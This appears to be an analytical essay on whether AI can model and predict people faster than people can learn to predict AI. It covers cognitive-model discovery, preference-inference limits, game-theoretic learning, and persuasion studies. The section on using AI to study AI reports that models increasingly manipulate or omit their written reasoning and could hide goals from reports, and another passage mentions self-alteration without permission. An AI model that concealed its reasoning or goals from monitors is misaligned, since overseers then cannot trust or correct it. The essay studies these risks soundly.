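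The system was up to 50% more accurate than other automated methods, and it predicted people's next actions in a simple grid world about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but worse at predicting purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Once it had written a program, it could reuse that program for later predictions with little computation, even in a new setting.

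The comparison favoured the method, because the ten people whose actions it predicted were carrying out routines that the researchers had first written as programs. People's ordinary behaviour is probably less like a program. Jha and colleagues did find that programs less tied to fixed states suited human players better.

### The work that people still did

None of these systems covers all the steps. Researchers chose the prediction tasks, mostly ones that psychologists or programmers already understood well. They also found the data or paid people to produce it, designed the procedure, and decided what counted as a good score. The language models came up with candidate models, the step that used to take the most expertise, and ordinary software did most of the scoring.

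The systems also didn't use their models of people to plan. Jha and colleagues predicted what people would do next but didn't have an AI use those predictions to help or outwit anyone, and Rmus and colleagues produced models for psychologists to study.

None of the language models improved itself either. Rmus and colleagues' models worked only from their prompts, with no further training. Zhang and colleagues describe a "self-improvement loop", but it only revises the model of the people in one story. It starts afresh with the next question, so answering more questions doesn't make the system better at building models of people.

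Rmus and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, and found that feedback on earlier attempts helped most. A self-improving AI would have to do the same kind of work. If it ran such tests on its own procedure and acted on the results, it would be improving its module for making modules. Sotala thinks this kind of improvement would have the largest effect.

### If minds are hard to modify

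Sotala's doubts about how easily minds can be modified apply to new modules too. He cites Richard Loosemore, who argues that there may be no way to derive a mind's overall behaviour from that of its interacting parts. If so, an AI could read every line of its own code and still not know what a change would do. Sotala replies that such an AI could make progress by systematically trying related architectures. It might create thousands of altered copies of itself, test them over a long period and delete the ones that got worse.

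Selection of this kind doesn't require anyone to understand the result. People have bred dogs for many generations to live and work alongside them, and many dogs will follow a pointing finger to food. A dog's mind is very different from a human one, and no breeder knew what to change in it. But a pet dog also has years of practice with the people who feed it, and researchers dispute how much of the skill dogs inherit. If most of it comes from practice, dogs are a better example of ordinary learning than of a purpose-built part.

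An AI might also avoid the difficulty by writing a separate program instead of changing its own mind, as Yudkowsky suggests and as the language models in these studies did. If it kept the program and consulted it regularly, the program would arguably count as a mental module, since a module needn't be in any particular place. This makes premise 4 easier to accept, but it also makes the ability less special, because a psychologist with four graphics processors can run the same software.

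A separate program also helps only if the AI consults it at the right moment. GPT-4o often failed to use the information it had about Mary and the mouldy crisps, and it might also fail to call a separate program. Vision works without anyone deciding to use it, and so would a built-in sense for people.

### General learning and purpose-built parts

Sotala's argument might seem out of date now that general learning methods work so well. Maia, for example, predicted human moves better than Leela because it was trained on human games. This suggests that an AI trying to understand people should collect more data about them instead of designing a module.

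But training can produce the specialised part. Maia is a specialist by Sotala's definition, although nobody wrote rules about people into it. Such a part can be tiny. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks of one to four artificial neurons to predict choices in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often did better than the classical models and could match larger networks.

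So the success of general learning counts against designing every part by hand, but premise 4 doesn't require that. An AI could train a small network on people's choices and attach it, much as developers do now. Knowing which assumptions to build in would still help, because a small network or program can learn from far fewer examples than a large one. Jha and colleagues' system had only 20 steps of behaviour from each person.

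### The supply of human data

Testing copies of itself would let an AI try out changes quickly, but it would not give the AI more people to test them on. If it wanted to know whether a new module predicts how people respond to bad news, it would need to observe people receiving bad news. It could simulate them, but then it would only learn whether the module's predictions matched the simulation.

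Old records reduce this problem, since an AI can score a million candidate programs on the same choices. If it scores enough programs, though, some will fit those choices by luck, which is why Rmus and colleagues kept a third group of participants until the end. Each such test uses up some unseen data, and their planning comparison seems to have rested on only 16 people.

Records also cover some situations much better than others. Laboratories have plenty of data on how people play slot machines and very little on how an official decides whether to shut down an AI. A language model's general knowledge may suggest candidates for poorly recorded situations, but the AI couldn't score them properly before it had to rely on them.

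Data about individuals is even scarcer. According to *Modeling individual differences in learning and memory using large language models*, cognitive modellers have traditionally favoured a single class of model for all participants, which limits how well they capture differences between people. Anna may react to wins and losses while her brother plays out of habit, and an average of their two programs would describe neither of them. The paper develops a way to generate models that capture more of these differences.

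### Good predictions from the wrong model

A search that rewards prediction may select a program that predicts people's behaviour without reflecting how they think. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, write that earlier automated methods often favoured accuracy over plausible structure. Their system adds a component that rejects invalid models and another that removes redundant parameters. On three tasks, it predicted about as well as models designed specifically for those tasks. Without the check on structure, the models tended to break known constraints on behaviour, and their parameters were less consistently related to other measures of the participants' thinking.

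People can at least inspect short programs. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a search that favours simplicity as well as accuracy. Some of the programs it found made new predictions, and the researchers confirmed several of them in existing data. A program that had only captured accidents of one data set would be unlikely to make new predictions that turned out to be correct.

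An AI that used its model only to forecast could often ignore whether it had the mechanism right. The mechanism matters more once the AI acts on its forecasts, because its actions change the situation. Suppose the AI's records of Anna came from machines that nearly always paid out. She would nearly always have stayed with the same machine, so the habit program and the reaction program would have scored about the same. If the AI now wanted her to leave machine A, it could try stopping the payouts. The reaction program predicts that this would work, but the habit program predicts that it wouldn't, and the AI couldn't tell from its records which was right.

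## Formal limits on inferring a mind and on two minds predicting each other

An AI could find out which program was right about Anna by stopping the payouts and watching her. But no amount of watching can settle some facts about a mind, and there are some predictions that two minds can't both get right. Researchers have proved several such limits, although a critic argues that one of the proofs shows much less than its authors claim.

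### What someone wants and how she reasons

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who already knows a person's policy, π, which is a complete description of what she would do in every situation. The observer tries to split π into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner, *p*, turns wants into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, good and bad. The pair fits her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

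An AI would need only π to predict her, but it would need *R* to help her, because if it just copied her chess moves, it would play as badly as she does.

Suppose a chess program scores each position it could reach, with higher scores for better positions. It chooses moves that lead to high scores, assuming that its opponent will choose moves that lead to low ones. If its programmer reversed the sign of every score and swapped "highest" and "lowest" throughout the code, the program would play exactly the same moves. Taken literally, the original code describes a program that wants to win and reasons well, while the altered code describes one that wants to lose and reasons as badly as possible.

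The same trick works for any planner, including one full of human biases. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

and the reversed account fits her behaviour exactly as well as the original.

Stranger accounts also fit her behaviour, such as a planner that ignores what she wants and outputs π regardless. She might then want anything, so behaviour alone puts no limit on *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI did on her behalf, her behaviour would still be consistent with some wants for which the AI would fall short by at least half of the largest possible amount.

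Researchers already knew that a person's behaviour doesn't fully reveal what she wants. Doubling every score, for example, changes neither her choices nor which outcomes she prefers. Watching her in more situations can resolve some other ambiguities, but it wouldn't help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

### Why the simplest account may be wrong

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the reversed account is only a few symbols longer than the program for the original, so simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between them.

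Some useless accounts may even be simpler than the true one. Any account that fits can produce π with one short extra instruction, which applies *p* to *R*, so no such account can be much simpler than π. An account in which she wants nothing and her planner just outputs π is hardly more complex than π, and neither is one in which she always wants exactly the action she takes.

The true account probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her policy records what she would pay but not how much of that is bias. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about such things vary between cultures, and even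 with the order of the questions. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

There is also a technical gap, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account is a single character long. But they would need to know the true account already, so this doesn't help an observer who is looking for it.

### When the difference affects prediction

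All these accounts predict the same behaviour, so an AI can predict what the person will do in familiar situations without choosing between them. The choice matters when something changes how she reasons. Suppose a coach improves a chess player's reasoning without changing what she wants. If she wants to win, she will win more often. On the reversed account she wants to lose, so better reasoning would help her lose.

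People would face the same problem with an AI that improved its planning but kept its goals. They might have predicted the old version perfectly, but to predict the new one they would need to know which features of the old version's behaviour came from its goals and which from its limited planning.

To make progress, the observer has to assume something about how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since they say what counts as reasoning well. The intentional stance includes one, the assumption of rationality. A common weaker assumption is that people usually choose well but make random errors, so that

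*P*(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

If one option is worth 2 units more than another, a person chooses it about 7.4 times as often. This rules out the reversed account, in which the person would choose better options less often.

It doesn't account for errors that people make consistently. Someone who keeps trying to quit smoking but relapses each time would seem to want to smoke. Researchers have therefore built specific biases into the planner, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and estimated those biases together with what the person wants. This works only to the extent that they have included the right biases.

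Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help us infer what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, paying to compare hands. She might want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

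If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that would work only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. Lindsey and colleagues tested labels like this in a language model by changing features with names like "Texas" and checking whether the effects matched the names. People can therefore investigate an AI's planner in a way that an AI can't easily investigate theirs.

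People judge one another's wants every day and often agree. Since the result applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Similar brains would be one source of these assumptions, but an alien mind would not have that source. A language model has read millions of passages in which people apply these assumptions, so it could imitate their judgements, but it would still be assuming that people mostly mean what they write about their wants.

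### Learning human behaviour from examples

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that their observer already knows the whole policy. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning a policy from examples is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that even moderately large cases can't be solved in practice.

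They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behaved in them. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, whose behaviour passes as human slightly more often than random behaviour would:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that are human-like in *s*. If 3 out of 10 possible replies to a remark would pass as human, a random reply passes 30% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by the margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as *n*, the size of the problem, grows, but not too quickly. Ingenia may fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly either.

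The proof connects her task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must decide which is true. If Ingenia had an efficient method of learning, the solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat the coin, a perfect program would have to exist. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

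Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI systems built in the near future can only be "decoys" of human thinking. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language, reports on a talk by van Rooij and limits the theorem to cases "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof treats two different problems as the same. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but Hirahara's hard problem allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work on human behaviour but fail on some of these other sources. It then wouldn't solve Hirahara's problem, so there would be no contradiction.

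Human behaviour has a lot of structure that such sources can lack. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Examples produced by a cryptographic hash function are at the other extreme, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. The proof allows for such data, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that people produce it.

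Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Every step still goes through, so learning to label these photographs would also be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. The same substitution works for telling bright images from dark ones, which is easy at any size. This second example avoids an objection that a defender could raise to the first, that success on one collection of fixed size doesn't show how the difficulty grows.

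The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It leaves open whether learning human behaviour is hard for some other reason, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy. One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour as unstructured as the hard cases. For example, people can follow all kinds of algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms scramble their input. But the training data might include the intermediate steps or the algorithm itself, which could make learning easy.

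A repaired proof of intractability would also have to rule out learning systems whose built-in assumptions suit human behaviour. Image networks learn quickly partly because their design suits natural images, and nobody knows whether some design suits human behaviour equally well.

### Two people matching pennies

The observers so far have studied someone who takes no notice of them. When two minds predict each other, each is trying to learn about something that is also learning. The standard example is the game matching pennies. Anna and Ben each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show it. If the pennies match, Anna wins Ben's, and if they differ, Ben wins hers.

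If Anna knew that Ben was about to show heads, she would show heads. If Ben knew that, he would show tails. They can't both predict correctly and act on their predictions. The solution in game theory is for each to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether players who simply learned about each other would reach a Nash equilibrium. In their setting, two players repeat a game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, sees the other's past moves, and starts with a probability for every strategy she thinks the other might be using. She revises these probabilities after each round and always makes the best move given her beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually learn to predict each other and play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium,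 provided that each gave the other's actual strategy some probability at the start. They called this small initial probability a grain of truth.

A short calculation shows why a grain is enough. Suppose Anna gives Ben's actual strategy an initial probability *w*. Whatever he does, the probability she assigned to the whole sequence of his moves is at least *w* times the probability his strategy gave it. Measured as surprisal, this means that

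her total surprisal ≤ the total surprisal of someone who knew his strategy + log₂(1/*w*)

If *w* is one in a thousand, not knowing his strategy adds at most about 10 bits to her total surprisal, however long the game lasts. She can't keep making much worse predictions than someone who knew his strategy, because the extra surprisal would soon exceed this limit.

It is hard to find beliefs with a grain of truth on both sides. Suppose Anna and Ben each assume that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, as a bent coin would, and estimate that probability from past rounds. Anna then shows whichever side Ben has shown more often, and Ben shows the opposite of the side Anna has shown more often. Unlike a bent coin's results, their choices come in runs that get longer and longer. An onlooker could easily learn to predict these choices, but neither player will notice the pattern because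 neither considered that kind of strategy.

Beliefs with a grain of truth exist in some simple cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best reply is always another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs include what the other actually does. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither considered.

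Leike and colleagues remark that a learner of this kind usually has to be more powerful than what it is learning about, but two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

### Why the problem looked impossible

In 1997, John Nachbar proved that for games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four apparently reasonable conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*:

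- Each player can learn to predict an opponent who uses any strategy in the set.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, never lead out of the set.
- For every strategy that uses chance, the set has one that doesn't, and that only makes choices to which the random strategy gives a reasonable probability.
- Each player can find a nearly best reply to her beliefs within the set.

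To see roughly why these conflict, suppose Anna's reply follows a fixed rule that doesn't use chance. Ben can see all the past moves, so he could work out her next move and play the opposite. This strategy is essentially her rule with heads and tails swapped, so it belongs to the set, and it beats her every time. But she is supposed to be able to learn any strategy in the set, and once she had learned this one, she would win nearly every round.

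Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good to her. Suppose someone adds tiny random amounts to the payoffs before the game begins. An exact tie then has probability zero, so each player always has a definite best choice. If Ben's choice is definite, Anna either fails to predict it or fails to take advantage of her prediction. Foster and Young concluded that, for almost all such payoffs, rational players would not learn to predict each other.

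### An oracle that can toss a coin

Leike and colleagues got around these results with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. A program can use it to check whether another program would output heads with a probability above, say, 40%, even if that other program queries the same oracle.

A reflective oracle avoids paradox because it can answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. If the oracle always answered "heads", the program would always output tails and the answer would be false. Always answering "tails" would fail in the same way. If the oracle answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, the program outputs each side half the time, and no answer is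 false.

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to this oracle could follow. The set includes every strategy an ordinary program could follow. It also includes the best replies of players whose beliefs cover the whole set, which is what a grain of truth requires. Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out because the set doesn't meet his condition on strategies that don't use chance. The payoffs in Foster and Young's argument are a problem only if they can be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equally good.

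Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it focused on players who don't know which game they are playing. They give a fuller proof, which implies that in matching pennies, two such players who care mostly about the next round will end up choosing almost at random. By then, each has learned the other's strategy and found that she can't exploit it.

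Players who don't know the game can get stuck. Leike and colleagues describe a player in Anna's position who repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and one in Ben's who always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but he believes that if he ever showed tails, he would probably never win again, so he never tries it and never finds out that he is wrong. To avoid this, a player can randomly pick one possible explanation of her situation, in proportion to how probable she thinks it is, act on it for a while and then pick again. With enough exploration of this kind, players approach an equilibrium.

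None of this gives a practical method. An ordinary program can produce approximations that get closer and closer to the oracle's answers, but it can never compute how close they are. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical.

All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, who would tend to resolve regresses like "she thinks that I think that she thinks" in the same way. If so, the solution suits two people better than a person and an alien mind, who would have less reason to resolve them alike.

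The theorems also concern players who try to be as rational as possible, and real people are easier to predict than such players. In many situations, people even want to be predictable. The two drivers on the narrow road would both gain if each knew which side the other would choose, so neither has a reason to hide their choice.

### Two predictors that can't both be right

Although matching pennies depends on what the players want, its central conflict does not. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) studies "inference devices", which include anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Each device has a setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and gives a yes-or-no answer. In Wolpert's sense, a computer can infer tomorrow's temperature if, for every possible temperature, someone can set it up so that it is certain to answer correctly whether tomorrow will have that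 temperature.

Every device has at least one question it cannot answer correctly. An example is "Will your answer be no?", because either yes or no would be wrong.

Two devices can create the same problem for each other. Suppose that at noon Anna has to write yes or no to answer "Will the computer print yes?" At the same moment, the computer has to answer "Will Anna write no?"

| Anna writes | The computer prints | Who is right |
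|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anna |
| Yes | No | The computer |
| No | Yes | The computer |
| No | No | Anna |

Anna is right when the answers match, and the computer is right when they differ, so exactly one of them is wrong every time, however clever they are. If they did this every day for a year and the computer was right on 90% of days, Anna would be right on the other 10%.

A stricter notion, strong inference, resembles a computer running another program. One device strongly infers another if someone can set it up to put the other device into any chosen setup and also answer correctly about that device's output. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves, in the same framework, that no two devices can strongly infer each other. If Anna and the computer could strongly infer each other, someone could set Anna up to make the computer answer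 the noon question about her while she correctly answered hers about it. The computer's answer would also have to be correct, and the table shows that both answers can't be correct.

Wolpert's argument doesn't depend on the laws of physics. The mathematician Laplace claimed that someone who knew enough about the present state of the universe could predict its whole future. Wolpert replies that such a prediction would fail even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness, because the predictor is part of what it has to predict. The result would also apply to a device with an oracle.

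But the theorem still allows one side to predict the other. If Anna had to write her answer a minute before noon and the computer could read it, the computer could be right every day. The theorem doesn't establish which side will have such an advantage, or how often either will be wrong about anything else. Few questions about people have the structure of the noon question. Whether Anna will order tea tomorrow doesn't depend on a computer's prediction, unless she learns of it and decides to prove it wrong.

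### Which side the limits hold back

More computing power wouldn't help with some of these problems. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy, and find that simplicity still doesn't single out the true account if running time counts towards complexity. Wolpert's contradiction is a matter of logic, so more computing power wouldn't remove it. Both results therefore apply to people and AI alike, although the more people can read an AI's internal workings, the less of an obstacle Armstrong and Mindermann's result is for them.

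In matching pennies, however, computing power could decide the game. Suppose Ben's strategy is a program that doesn't use chance, and Anna has a copy and a faster computer. She can run his program before each round and win every time. If Ben tried to do the same to her, his program would have to run hers, which runs his, and so on without end. An AI with enough computing power might similarly be able to consider every strategy a person could plausibly follow, while the person could consider only a few of the AI's. But computing power can't replace information, and Anna's faster computer would be far less useful without the copy.

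Extra computing power helps little on an intractable problem. If the work doubles with each additional unit of size, a computer a thousand times faster can solve problems only about ten units larger in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If van Rooij and colleagues are right about learning human behaviour, an AI's speed would therefore help it less than one might expect. The same would be true of people trying to learn an AI's behaviour from examples.

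Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is also the only one of these results that would rule out even rough models, because it covers programs that need only do slightly better than chance. But the theorem applies to arbitrary data, and human behaviour is not arbitrary. The chess program Maia learned to predict about half of people's moves with an ordinary amount of computation.

The other results concern certainty, complete knowledge, or learning that works against every opponent in a large set. A useful model can fall far short of all three. If Anna notices that Ben shows heads slightly too often after losing, she might predict 55% of his choices correctly. At a penny a round, she would gain about 10 pence every hundred rounds, without knowing what he wants, how he reasons or what he would do in any other game.

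## Which side would gain as both learn

Premise 5 is that an AI may change faster than people can learn to predict it. Whether it does depends on how fast people learn, how often the AI changes, and how much of what people have learned still applies after each change. A small model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

### Study against change

Suppose Anna's job is to predict what an AI will do. Her error starts at 100%, meaning that she knows nothing specific about this AI, and each month of study halves it. Each time the AI changes, a share *c* of her knowledge goes out of date. If each version lasts *T* months and her error is *e* just before one change, then just before the next change it will be

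*e*<sub>next</sub> = 2<sup>−*T*</sup> [*e* + *c*(1 − *e*)]

Suppose her error has fallen to 20% when a new version makes half of her knowledge useless. Her error jumps to 60%, and she needs about 1.6 months to bring it back to 20%. If each new version arrives sooner than that, she stops improving. She would need 2.3 months if the new version made all her knowledge useless, but only about two weeks if it were similar enough to the old one that she lost only a tenth.

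If the changes continue at the same rate, her error eventually settles at a level where her study makes up for each loss. The table shows that level, measured just before each change.

| How long each version lasts | She loses everything | She loses half | She loses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 month | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| About a week | 84% | 73% | 35% |

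She does much better when versions resemble each other, but small changes add up. Losing a tenth of her knowledge every week leaves her slightly worse off than losing half of it every month. If versions were replaced more and more often and she still lost a tenth of her knowledge each time, her error would climb back towards 100%.

The result depends on how many times she can halve her error before the AI changes again. If the AI changed twice as often and she learned twice as fast, she would be no worse off.

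An AI that studied people would face a much smaller *c*, because people's brains hardly change. Its error would keep falling until only people's real unpredictability was left. But the AI could damage its knowledge of people by altering itself, as happened to Diplomacy agents that started by imitating people and then trained further through self-play. It would then have to relearn things about people even though they had not changed.

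### How often the leading model changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines language models' scores on many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from the news site The Decoder.

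Suppose Anna studies each new leader at the speed assumed above. If she had to start from scratch each time, her error would be about 33% when the next leader took over. If she lost only a tenth of her knowledge at each change, it would be about 5%. The turnover is therefore weak evidence about premise 5 unless we also know how much she can learn about the next leader from the current one's behaviour.

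A change of leader is also a poor sign that any AI has changed how it thinks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it about two weeks later. Gemini had not changed that day, so someone who worked with it had nothing new to learn.

The steps can also be tiny. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.4 and GPT-5.2, released the following month, 153.8, but the uncertainty range around each score spans about nine points. The index measures how well models do on tests, so two models could reach the same score in very different ways.

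Each change of leader adds one to this count, whether the way models work has changed a lot or a little. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the top score has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Anyone predicting AI behaviour probably had more to relearn after that release than after most later changes of leader.

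The models also did not make these changes themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now do much of the troubleshooting for its researchers, but that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

Current models may learn little between releases. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI found little evidence that they did. Understanding people is different from playing a board game, but if models also fail to build on their experience of people, they would get better at understanding them mainly when developers train a new version.

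### Using AI to study AI

People can use language models to help them study an AI. Lindsey and colleagues divided a small Claude model's activity into 30 million features, and labelling them all at one minute each would take a person about 250 working years. A language model could do much of this labelling. It could also propose experiments or write programs that predict another model's choices, as language models already do for human choices.

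People can check some of this work without trusting the AI that did it. If the AI reports what a feature stands for, they can test the label by changing the feature, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. A report that a model has no hidden goals would be much harder to check, because the AI might have missed them or, if it had the same goals, left them out.

Pachocki expects people to depend on such help. He thinks OpenAI is unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, at least without more powerful AI. People would then need one AI they didn't fully understand to explain another.

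He also describes how OpenAI tries to keep its models readable. It rewards the results of a model's written reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. He says this now works less well for several reasons. The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. Models have also got better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

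The numerical model assumes that Anna always learns at the same speed, but a new version of the AI can also be harder to study than the last one. AI tools would have to make up for the added difficulty before they gave people any net gain.

Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors trained on its internal activity. Whether people keep up with the models may depend on how developers divide their growing supply of automated research between making models more capable and making them easier to understand. He says progress on monitoring has usually come with general progress in AI, so the two goals overlap.

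### Refusing changes and changing habits

If people control when an AI changes, they can wait until they understand the current version. Suppose Anna's employer refuses every new version until her error falls to 10%. The employer would wait 3.3 months between versions if each one made all her knowledge useless, 2.5 months if it made half of it useless, and about four weeks if it made a tenth useless. The rule would give developers a reason to make each version resemble the last.

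Pachocki favours something like this. He writes that developers must scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared standards. But he thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is the need to defend against other AIs. A company that waited for Anna might worry about a rival that didn't, so he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce the standards. Neither the slowdowns nor the standards would help with an AI that altered itself without permission.

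People could also make themselves harder to predict. If drivers learned that an insurer's AI treated late-night trips as a sign of risk, some would take a taxi instead. The AI's old records of those drivers would then be misleading. In the model, this would raise the AI's *c*.

They could do this only if they knew what the AI's predictions relied on, and changing a habit takes effort. The insurer would also soon have records of the new behaviour from thousands of drivers. People can change their habits much more easily than how they remember or reason, so an AI that had learned about memory and reasoning would lose less accuracy.

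### Persuasion as a practical test

Persuading someone may require a good model of them, so persuasion experiments can show whether AI already has a practical advantage over people, and whether people catch up after studying the AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a language model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

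The human persuaders included professional fundraisers, the top 10% of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
|---|---|---|
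| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching is the closest thing here to a test of whether people can catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their own conversations to see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they became only about 1 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance.

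In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Most of the change in political opinion had also faded by September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The lasting difference between the AI and the human persuaders was small, though an AI that talks to someone every day wouldn't have to rely on a single conversation.

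### Knowing the person or supplying facts

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could say. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

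Coaching helped little because, although the debaters could see what the AI was doing, they couldn't type fast enough to copy it. So understanding an AI's method is not always enough to match the AI.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same group that was later published in *Science*, directly tested whether knowing the individual made AI more persuasive. In it, 19 language models talked to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained using personal details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1.

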